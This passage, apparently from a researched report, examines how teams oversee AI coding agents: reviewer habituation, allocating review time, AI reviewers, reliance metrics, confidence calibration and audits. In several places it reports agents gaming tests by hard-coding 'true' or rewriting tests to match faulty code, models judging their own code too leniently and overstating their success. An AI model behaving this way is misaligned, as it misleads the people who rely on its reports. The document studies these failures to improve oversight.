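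A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault. An export that occasionally includes another customer's invoice could run for months before anyone complains, and code that is just hard to maintain never triggers a revert. Reverts per developer also rose 1.4 times, and their share of all changes fell only because other changes grew faster.

Data that Osmani cites from the analytics company Faros AI are less comforting. Faros tracked 22,000 developers as their teams moved from low to high use of AI. Incidents per pull request rose by 243%, and merges without any review rose by 31%. Osmani warns that Faros sells products in this market, and that teams that adopt AI quickly may be changing in other ways at the same time. The figures are consistent with a flat revert rate, because many incidents are fixed without a revert.

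### Whether reviewers stop looking

The company's records show how often people commented, but not whether individual reviewers became less careful with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for such a change in public records of pull requests that agents submitted to open-source projects between January and July 2025. Their sample was the 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests. They put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths and pooled the results.

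Reviewers approved 27.9% of the time in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Requests for changes fell by half, from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. But only 52% of reviewers became more approving between the first and second halves of their reviews, while 28% became less approving and the rest didn't change.

Habituation would explain these figures, but so would a growing backlog that pushes reviewers to approve code. Reviewers may also have learned that the agents' code deserved more trust, perhaps because the agents had improved.

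Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had only adjusted their trust would have approved more but inspected the code as closely as before. This argument isn't very convincing. Most review comments point out a problem, so better code would bring more approvals and fewer comments even from someone who read every line. And a reviewer who has good reason to trust an agent more should spend less time on its work.

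In the same projects, approval of people's pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Reviewers were therefore not becoming lenient about everything. They may have become more lenient toward agents, but improvements in the agents would also produce this divergence, and the main agents in the data all received updates that year.

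Two results suggest that improvement in the agents doesn't fully explain the rise in approval. People who reviewed several agents became more approving of Copilot, Devin and Codex by similar amounts, between 8.7 and 9.8 percentage points, which would be a coincidence if each agent had improved at its own pace. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the calendar date did. Neither result is strong. The first is based on 75 reviewer-agent pairs, and approval fell in the ten that involved Cursor. The second is uncertain because reviewers gain experience as time passes, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

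The evidence about workload is just as ambiguous. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers may have been busier, but this figure includes waiting time, so it is weak evidence of how long anyone spent reading. Settling the matter would require a measure of the quality of the agents' code, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge they didn't have. Habituation is plausible, particularly since people answering permission prompts seem to habituate within a single session, but these records can't show that reviewers let more faults through.

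In September, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether the same reviewers' comments had become vaguer. The reviewers commented less often, but the 10,104 comments studied showed no clear decline in the variety of words, the number of references to specific code or the share that asked for action. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last.

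The researchers did find a subtler drift when they used a language model to represent each comment's meaning as a list of numbers. A person's later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would produce, but people drifted in different directions, perhaps just because they had moved on to different code. A classifier that used this drift to tell late comments from early ones scored 0.74, compared with 0.71 for answering "late" every time. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in how technical the comments were. A team lead therefore can't expect to spot a reviewer whose scrutiny is fading by reading their comments.

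### How to divide ten hours of reading

If a team can't read everything carefully, it has to choose what to read. Suppose the accounting team receives 100 changes a day and has 600 minutes for reviewing them. Ninety are low-risk, such as new labels and layouts. Each has a 1% chance of containing a fault that would take one working day to put right. The other ten are high-risk, such as changes to tax or access rules, and each has a 10% chance of a fault that would take 20 working days. A reviewer who spends *t* minutes on a change finds a fault in it with probability

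$$1-e^{-t/15}$$

At this rate, 6 minutes of reading finds 33% of faults, 15 minutes finds 63% and an hour finds 98%. The expected loss from a change is the chance of a fault, times the loss, times the chance that the reviewer misses it. Adding this up over all the changes gives the loss for the day:

| How the team spends 600 minutes | Expected loss (working days) |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes on every change | 14.0 |
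| 60 minutes on each high-risk change, none on the rest | 1.3 |
| The same, but one high-risk change is filed as low-risk | 3.1 |

Without any review, the loss would be 20.9 days, so reviewing every change equally reduces it surprisingly little. Reading only the high-risk changes for half the time, or 30 minutes each, would already cut the loss to 3.6 days. On these numbers, another minute on a high-risk change is more useful than the first minute on a low-risk one until every high-risk change has had about 79 minutes.

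By the same arithmetic, with these losses, a minute of reading saves more than a minute of repair until each high-risk change has had about 62 minutes, so 600 minutes is close to the right total. If the losses were one hour and 20 hours instead of days, the reviewer should stop after 31 minutes, because more reading would be excessive supervision even for risky code.

The example leaves out fatigue, and few people could read difficult code equally well for ten hours. It also assumes that somebody sorted the changes correctly. In the misfiled case, 2.0 of the 3.1 days come from the one risky change that nobody read. The invoice export could easily be that change. "Add download button" sounds like interface work, but the change contains a new query that fetches invoices, and a missing condition in that query could show one customer another's data.

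Random sampling can find such mistakes. Suppose the reviewer spends two minutes on each of 20 randomly chosen changes from the low-risk pile, checking only that they belong there, and reads any misfiled change as carefully as the other risky ones. If one of the 91 changes in the pile is misfiled, she has a 22% chance of picking it, and the expected loss falls from 3.1 days to 2.8. On a day when nothing is misfiled, taking those 40 minutes from the high-risk changes adds about 0.1 days to the loss.

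The larger benefit is that the team learns where its sorting rule fails. After ten such days she has sampled 200 changes and can expect to have found about two misfiled ones, which is enough to show that the rule ignores new database queries. She has to sample at random, because checking only suspicious-looking changes wouldn't show how often innocent-looking ones are misfiled. Finding none in 200 wouldn't prove that the rule works, because she would still find none about 11% of the time if one change in 91 were misfiled.

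Many teams have no reliable way to sort changes for review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), an article on the news site VentureBeat, reports a survey by the publisher LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished the questionnaire. In the survey, 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code-review tool, sponsored the survey and benefits from both findings, though the second fits He and colleagues' records, in which pull requests grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers.

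Osmani recommends judging a change by what happens if it breaks, how long the code will live and how many people need to understand it. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that changes to payments, authorisation rules, database structure and shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever wrote the code. A team can apply much of this advice with a fixed rule based on which files a change touches. Such a rule is cruder than a model's judgment of risk, but the agent that wrote the change can't get around it by arguing that the change is safe.

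### Reading the code or specifying what it should do

Some teams no longer require people to review code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product that an OpenAI team built entirely with Codex agents. The repository was empty in August 2025. Five months later it held about a million lines of code from roughly 1,500 merged pull requests, and the team had grown from three engineers to seven. People may review a pull request but don't have to. The agent checks its own changes, requests reviews from other agents and keeps revising until they approve.

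The engineers focus on turning users' feedback into acceptance criteria and building tools that let an agent start the application, operate it in a browser and read its logs. Automatic checks reject code that breaks the rules about which parts of the system may depend on which others. Few of the checks block a merge because, in Lopopolo's words, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible for a team that produced code slowly.

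The engineers could have read all the code, but it would have taken much of their day. Each engineer averaged 3.5 pull requests a day, and the million lines were spread over 1,500 pull requests, or about 670 lines per pull request. At ten lines a minute, which is only a guess, each engineer would have spent almost four hours a day reading. Skipping this reading did create some work later. The team spent every Friday cleaning up poor code until it wrote its standards into the repository and had agents do the cleaning continuously.

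*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, by StrongDM co-founder McCarthy (2026), sets out two rules at the security software company: people must not write code, and they must not review it. Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration, compares this approach to a "Dark Factory", a term for a team in which nobody looks at the code.

McCarthy's account also gives a good reason not to trust tests too easily. His team's agents soon found shortcuts, such as passing a narrowly written test with code that always returned "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match faulty code. The team responded by writing scenarios that describe what a user is trying to do from start to finish, and often kept them outside the codebase. A language model estimates what share of runs through these scenarios would satisfy the user. To run thousands of scenarios an hour safely, the team built working imitations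 of the outside services its product depends on, including Slack and Google Docs.

Both accounts show that teams can work this way, but neither gives a defect rate, so readers can't tell how often it fails. OpenAI's product was an internal beta with hundreds of users. Lopopolo writes that nobody yet knows whether a system built this way stays coherent over years, and warns other teams not to expect similar results without a similar investment.

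People who object to giving up human review often start with responsibility. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) criticises StrongDM for treating review as an obstacle when its product is security infrastructure. A more practical objection is that a scenario tests only what somebody thought of, while a person reading the invoice query might notice a missing condition. Reading code also spreads knowledge of the system through a team, as Osmani points out, and the team will need it during an outage.

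These are good reasons to read code carefully, but much review isn't careful. In the LeadDev survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, but 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and another 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. A test scenario that tries to download another customer's invoices will probably protect that customer better than a reviewer who skims the query.

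People disagree about this partly because their situations differ. Corrections are easy for a new internal tool whose users can quickly report a fault. They are harder for the accounting company once it has sent customers wrong invoices. *Harness Engineering - first thoughts*, a reply to Lopopolo on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, argues that automation should direct people's attention to where it matters most, not necessarily try to remove it. That seems the most sensible position for such a company.

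Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, considers teams in which people and agents both write code, and explores requiring each change to pass automatic checks before a person reviews it. Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, similarly expects the author of a change to supply evidence that it works, so that reviewers can concentrate on risk and intent. For the invoice export, the author could attach the results of the agreed acceptance tests and a sample file. The reviewer would then spend most of her time on the query and on whether the tests cover it. The team could also borrow an idea from StrongDM and keep a few tests where the coding agent can neither see nor change them, even for code that people read.

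### AI reviewers and shared mistakes

AI reviewers are cheap enough to read everything, and they are improving quickly. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 1,000 past pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had later confirmed. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and the other half were found afterwards. The best AI reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its top five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97. The figure for a model from five months earlier was 47.7%, so current reviewers may well do better.

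The AI reviewers' performance fell by as much as 25.5% on another 800 changes from two large private repositories. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. The AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of files, which are some of the changes that most need a second look. People were better at catching code that would be hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs.

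Combining the AI reviewer's findings with those of the original human reviewers would have caught 82.1% of the bugs. People caught exactly half of the bugs only because of how Yang and colleagues assembled the set, so the human share needs careful interpretation. If people and the AI reviewer had missed bugs independently, they would have caught 86% together, but the AI reviewer did worse on the bugs that people had missed (64%) than on those they had caught (80%). The combined figure also assumes that people read as carefully with an AI reviewer as without one, but at the company in He and colleagues' study, automated review partly replaced human review.

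The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, so a team with 100 changes a day would have about 600 comments to sort through. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often judge correct code to have failed its requirements. Such errors may help explain a result from Microsoft, where Kaia Newman and three co-authors surveyed 2,590 developers. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), an article the site labels as AI-generated, developers said AI review made their own reviews faster and better, but those who used it had just as much trouble keeping up with pull requests as those who didn't.

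In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review code that the same agents wrote. The reviewer may then make the same mistake as the author. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of faults will together miss only 9% if their misses are unrelated, but still 30% if they miss the same ones. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family are likely to miss mostly the same faults, because they share a design and training. It adds that a reviewer with no outside specification can only compare the code with itself. If the agent wrongly included cancelled invoices and wrote a test that expects them, another copy of the model will find that the code and the test agree.

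This changes how much an AI reviewer helps in the 600-minute example. If one checks the whole low-risk pile and catches 64% of the faults there, the loss on the day with the misfiled change falls from 3.1 working days to about 1.3. But if the reviewer shares the blind spot that produced the fault in the misfiled change, the loss falls only to about 2.5.

Models also seem to review code too leniently in the same conversation where they wrote it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models and found that they rated code changes as more correct and less risky when the changes appeared to be their own work. This made them more likely to approve insecure changes, especially ones that appeared in their previous turn. Starting the review in a new session is easy but may not help much. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviews in the same session with reviews in a new one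 and found that the new session did only slightly better, a difference that could have been due to chance.

In his main experiment, Song tested reviewers from different companies on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by a Claude model. Two reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than one from a different company. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The evidence is also fragile because Song had to discard one set of reviews that he couldn't authenticate, and the records of the other same-model reviews lack the original output.

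Buying the second model from another company doesn't guarantee independence, either. Song cites earlier research on more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors.

For the accounting team, giving the reviewing agent the acceptance criteria is probably more useful than choosing a different brand of model. The rule that cancelled invoices don't belong in the export came from the finance department, so it doesn't depend on the coding agent's assumptions. Given that rule, even another copy of the same model has a good chance of noticing that the code breaks it. If nobody asked the finance department, a second model will have to guess whether to include cancelled invoices, as the first did.

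## Measuring whether a team relies on its agents too much or too little

A high approval rate can't show whether a team relies on its agents too much, and neither can a flat revert rate. The team has to know two things about each change: whether the code was sound, and whether somebody accepted it. The first is much harder to find out. Suppose for now that the accounting team has managed it for 200 changes:

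| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Faulty | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The over-reliance rate is the share of faulty changes that the team accepted, 14 of 20, or 70%. The under-reliance rate is the share of sound changes that it rejected, 18 of 180, or 10%. Both rates can be high at once if reviewers reject changes for reasons that have little to do with whether the code works.

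Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, so it can make review look worse than accepting everything unread. The team made the right decision on 168 of the 200 changes, or 84%, while accepting everything would have been right 90% of the time. But if a faulty acceptance is given a weight of 20 and a needless rejection a weight of 1, the team's weighted error total is 14 × 20 + 18 × 1, or 298, compared with 400 for accepting everything.

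Rejecting everything, though, would have given a total loss of only 180. With these weights, the team would have done better to write all 200 changes by hand than to review them as it did. Its review beats both accepting everything and rejecting everything only if a faulty acceptance is between 3 and about 11.6 times as bad as a needless rejection. This range doesn't account for the reviewers' time.

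### Accepting too many changes, or the wrong ones

A team that lets through too many faults may be accepting too much of its agents' work, or it may be accepting about the right amount but choosing the wrong work to accept. More caution would help in the first case but do little in the second. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the two problems in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. In their set-up, a person forms an answer, sees the AI's recommendation and chooses between them. The person's reliance level is how often they go with the AI when the two disagree. They compare this with the reliance level of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, knows from it how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the likelier one. They count a person as over-relying only if they follow the AI more often than this ideal would.

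Code reviewers rarely have their own version of a change to compare, so the measure needs adapting. Suppose that when a reviewer rejects a change, a person writes it correctly instead, and that the only useful thing the reviewer can see is whether the change touches a database query. Forty changes do, and 14 of those are faulty. Of the other 160, 6 are faulty. Accepting a change with a chance *p* of being faulty is the better choice when 20*p* is less than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is below about 4.8%. The ideal reviewer therefore accepts the 160 changes (3.75% faulty) and rejects the 40 (35% faulty).

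| Policy | Changes accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 200 | 400 |
| The team's actual decisions | 176 | 298 |
| Best use of the information while accepting 176 | 176 | 248 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 180 |
| Best use of the information | 160 | 146 |

The team's loss is 152 higher than the ideal reviewer's. About 102 of that is reliance loss, from accepting 176 changes when 160 would have been right. The other 50 is discrimination loss, from failing to pick the best 176. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the better blanket policy and the ideal (34 here). If the results add up to more than 1, as they do here, the team would have done better with the blanket policy.

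The split depends heavily on what a reviewer could have known. If careful reading would have revealed every fault, the ideal cost would be zero, and a reviewer who had to accept exactly 176 changes could have rejected all 20 faulty ones and 4 sound ones. Discrimination loss would then account for 294 of the 298. The split also depends on the cost of each error. If accepting a faulty change cost the same as rejecting a sound one, the ideal reviewer would accept all 200 changes, so this team would be relying on its agents too little even though it accepted 70% of their faulty changes.

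Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments using an optimistic estimate of what an ideal decision-maker could achieve, then checked their conclusions against a more cautious estimate. In one experiment, people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had made participants over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall in their performance. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The experiment didn't involve code review, but its results give some reason to doubt that telling reviewers to be more sceptical will achieve much.

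### What a clean track record supports

A team deciding how closely to check an agent needs to estimate how often it is wrong. Suppose the agent has made 60 interface changes and thorough checks have found no faults. If each change independently has a chance *p* of being faulty, the chance that *n* in a row are sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

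$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sixty clean changes therefore support a claim that the fault rate is below about 5%, or one in every 20 changes, though the true rate may be far lower. Supporting a claim of 1% takes about 300 clean changes. A single fault among the 60 raises the bound to nearly 8%, and the team would then need about 93 changes in total, with no second fault, to bring it back to 5%.

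This assumes that the checks find every fault. If they find only a share *d*, the bound becomes roughly 3/(*dn*), so 60 clean changes with checks that catch half the faults support a bound of only about 10%. The share can also be zero without anybody noticing. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes a system in which a second agent reviews the first one's answers. The system had reported successful reviews when the reviewer received only part of its input. The paper also shows how little a short record can establish. In a pilot of 20 turns, the second agent raised a material point in eight, so the 95% interval for the rate is 19.1% to 63.9%.

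The changes also have to be independent, and agent work often isn't. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared ways of running AI code review on eight cases with planted defects, running each case three times. One arrangement found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14. Treating these as 24 independent trials gives a *p*-value of 0.017, which most researchers would call significant, but accounting for there being only eight cases raises it to 0.0625. Similarly, if the accounting team's 60 interface changes came from ten briefs, and changes from one brief tend to succeed or fail together, the record gives closer to ten independent cases' worth of evidence, and the bound is then about 26%.

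Switching to a new model weakens the record because the bound applies only to the system that produced that record. The new model may be better on average and still fail at something the old one handled well. Strictly, the record starts again from zero, and 20 clean changes from the new model support a bound no lower than 14%. Most teams would reasonably give the old record some credit, since successive models tend to do well on similar work, but no formula determines how much.

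Success on one kind of task can also be a poor reason to trust an agent with another. OpenAI's agents had estimated success rates of 79% on one kind of work and 25% on another. A change in supervision matters too. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) considers the same patch in two settings. If a developer reads the patch before accepting it, the main question is whether it is correct and fits the surrounding code. If the agent commits it without review, the team also needs evidence of how much damage a failure would do and whether the agent behaves consistently. A year without incidents under careful review may be partly due to the reviewers.

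### Calibration of the agent's own confidence

If an agent could reliably report which of its changes were doubtful, reviewers would know where to look. Two scores measure how well its stated confidence matches its results. Expected calibration error sorts the changes into groups with similar stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence *pᵢ* and the outcome *yᵢ*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

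$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr| \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better for both measures. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in each of ten changes, of which seven are right, and 60% in each of another ten, of which five are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 20 and 10 percentage points, which average to a calibration error of 0.15. A third measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

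| Stated confidence in the two groups | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as reported | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 60% for every change | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 50%, after correction | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |

The middle row is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which change to read. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point with a code-reviewing agent that reports 70% confidence for every submission. The Brier score penalises giving every submission the same number, but it also depends on how often the agent succeeds. An agent that is right 95% of the time can report 95% for everything and score 0.0475, which looks excellent. For this reason, *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) recommends a skill score, which is the proportional improvement over always stating the average success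 rate. In the example, the skill score is about −6% for the original reports and +4% after correction.

Real coding agents have done worse than this hypothetical one. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult tasks from a benchmark of changes to real software. After a model finished a patch, another copy of the same model inspected the code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

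| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Calibration error fell for all three models when the reviewing copy was told to look for bugs first. For the GPT model, however, confidence fell by nearly the same amount on good patches as on bad ones. A simple statistical correction of its original estimates cut the calibration error to 0.01, much lower than bug-hunting did, but this correction can't show which patches are faulty. Estimates made before any code existed distinguished successes from failures slightly better than estimates made after reading the patch, though with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch raises the model's confidence,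 as it might a person's.

These models date from late 2025, and the tasks were hard for them. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested newer agents on software tasks that they completed about 73% of the time. Models that read the agent's full record and directly stated their confidence that it had succeeded had calibration errors of 0.18 to 0.20. In the paper's own method, a model instead broke the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims, such as that the bug is gone and that nothing else broke. The model estimated the chance that each was true, and the method multiplied these probabilities. The best version cut the calibration error to 0.09 and cost 4 to 7 cents per estimate.

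The method was no better at picking out the failures than asking the same model directly, with an AUROC of 0.57 against 0.66. Its Brier score was 0.20, the same as a fixed answer of 73% would have scored. A team facing a new kind of task wouldn't know to say 73%, so the method is still useful, but mostly as an estimate of the average. It helps more with deciding how much of the agent's work to review than with deciding which changes to review.

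The ability to pick out failures affects how much review a team needs. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a procedure that sets a reliability target for people and agent together, searches for the policy that meets it with the least human review, and tests that policy on new cases. Two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same 76% target.

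Good calibration on one kind of work may not carry over to another. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, asked three older models how confident they were that their code was secure. On self-contained Python functions, 9% to 17% of outputs were insecure or didn't work even though the model was at least 80% confident. On patches for known vulnerabilities in existing projects, the figure was 70% to 83%. The two sets of tasks differed in language, difficulty and size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. But a team that had checked its agent's confidence only on small functions would have greatly underestimated how often the agent would be confident in bad patches.

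### Inserted faults

To fill in the reliance table, a team needs to know which changes were faulty without relying on the reviewer's verdict. The most direct way is to add changes with known faults to the review queue, among the ordinary ones, and make sure that none reaches customers. The experiment in which 1,053 testers saw a dangerous command used this method on permission prompts.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) applies it to people supervising a coding agent. Each participant worked through six Python tasks, in which the agent's code had no defect, a blatant defect or a silent one that passed the visible checks. Participants could run the code, edit it and question the agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) summarises a controlled study of this kind with 36 participants. They missed silent defects but were still confident, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for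 evidence that would expose a particular fault.

A test that contains only faulty changes rewards reviewers who reject everything. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) avoids this by testing its checks on 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. The checks stopped 64 of the 65 defects, but the AI reviewers that caught the most defects also rejected the most clean changes. Most of their objections to the clean changes identified real weaknesses, so "clean" was partly a matter of opinion. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) tested how models review and fix five pull requests that were already correct. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs, while Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 runs and removed the feature in the other 5.

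Inserted faults test detection of only the kinds of fault somebody thought to insert. *The Specification as Quality Gate* reports small experiments in which an AI reviewer found all five textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step early, every time. For faults that only someone with knowledge of the business would recognise, detection ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the fault. The accounting team would learn more from planting an export that includes cancelled invoices than from planting a misplaced bracket.

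Measuring over-reliance by inserting faults would also take a long time. If reviewers accept 14 of 20 inserted faults, the 95% interval for the over-reliance rate runs from about 46% to 88%. Inserting many more faults at once would narrow the interval, but reviewers who encounter a fault in every third change will probably read more carefully than usual.

### Audits of random samples

In an audit, someone examines a random sample of ordinary changes far more thoroughly than the original reviewer could. This finds the faults that agents really make. The sample needs to include rejected changes, which teams tend to forget. If the accounting team audited only its 176 accepted changes, it would learn that 8% were faulty. It couldn't calculate an over-reliance rate without knowing how many faults its reviewers had stopped, and it would learn nothing about under-reliance. If it audited half of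 each group, it would find about 7 faults among 88 accepted changes and 3 among 12 rejected ones. Doubling these counts gives the totals of 14 and 6 for the full groups.

In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) audited agents' attempts to make open-source software faster. They rebuilt the software before and after each change and measured its speed. Of 30 merged changes, 18 made the software faster, by at least as much as the agent had claimed if it gave a figure. Another 3 fell short of the agent's claim, and 9 had no significant benefit or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the software behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Of 23 rejected changes, 6 delivered the improvement the agent had promised.

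Qi and colleagues warn against comparing the groups, so these numbers should not go straight into the reliance table. The merged changes were chosen partly because they were practical to measure, the rejected ones were chosen because they came with a measurement, and the two groups were judged by different standards. Neither group was a random sample. The audit does establish that a merge is weak evidence of quality. The agents' own tests would have been little help, since in 17 of the 28 cases where they ran, they also passed on the old, slow code. The best predictor of acceptance was the project's history. Projects that had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests accepted 33% of these changes, and projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%.

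Auditors make mistakes too. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), two people independently judged 35 suspected security failures in agents' repairs as real, partly real or false alarms, and agreed on 28. Auditors are also likely to miss the same subtle faults as the reviewers before them. If the accounting team's auditors recognised all 6 faults that reviewers had rejected but only 7 of the 14 they had accepted, the team would calculate an over-reliance rate of 54% instead of 70%.

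### Incidents, reverts and questionnaires

Incidents and reverts take no extra work to collect, and they reflect harm that somebody noticed. However, they arrive late and cover only one cell of the table, the faulty changes that the team accepted. They leave out sound changes that a reviewer sent back for no good reason. A team that judges itself by incidents alone therefore has a reason to add checks after each incident but never a reason to remove any.

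Asking developers about later faults is even less precise. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), 99.1% of 116 survey respondents said they had at least once accepted AI code that later revealed a subtle bug, so that question can't distinguish careful teams from careless ones. Asking how often it happened is more informative, and respondents who said they read code carefully reported fewer such bugs. But both answers are self-reported, and people who think of themselves as careful may overstate how carefully they read and understate how many bugs they accepted.

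Questionnaires about reliance in general have the same difficulty. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) concludes that the software engineers it surveyed generally relied on AI output appropriately, largely because most rejected deploying generated code without review. But they may well review everything and still miss most of the faults. Felder and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people's impressions were the opposite of the results. Experienced open-source developers took longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster, and people who wrote code with an AI assistant introduced more vulnerabilities but rated their code as more secure.

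Trust is a belief, however, and the simplest way to measure a belief is to ask. Before an audit, each reviewer could write down what share of the accepted changes in each category they expect to be faulty. A reviewer who expects 2% for database queries, when the audit finds 20%, trusts the agents too much on those queries and can correct for it.

None of this measures whether anybody understands the code. *Offloading Score* (2026) illustrates another definition of over-reliance, based on how well developers can answer questions about the system they have just submitted. By that standard, a team could accept only sound changes, score perfectly on the reliance table, and still rely on its agents too much.

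## Helping people judge a particular piece of agent work

The accounting team may learn from an audit that its reviewers accept too many faulty database changes, but a reviewer looking at the invoice export still doesn't know whether that change is faulty. To find out, she needs evidence that would look different if the code were wrong. A summary can be just as fluent when the code is wrong, so it may increase her trust without helping her decide what to accept.

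### Explanations

Researchers hoped that people would spot bad advice more easily if an AI system explained it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 online workers. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law school admission questions, with advice from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The researchers chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people. Some participants saw the model's answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or, for the law questions, a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared.

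On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, because it made people more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. When the model was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on beer reviews and law questions but 5% more accurate on book reviews, perhaps because most people could spot the model's mistakes there without help.

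Explanations can work better when they make an AI's answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 people had to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw its route drawn on the maze, which went through a wall if the suggestion was wrong. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions on the largest mazes, where following a line is far quicker than solving the maze. The drawn route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes.

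Giving the same route in words ("left, up, right") was no better than giving no explanation. None of the 15 people who saw the line turn blue after crossing a wall accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

In the mazes, every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. A coding agent's explanation may have none even when the code is wrong, because it can describe the code the agent meant to write. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a review by Fok and Weld, which concluded that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. If the agent writes that the export returns only the current customer's invoices, the reviewer still has to read the query to check. A link to the line that sets this condition would save her some searching.

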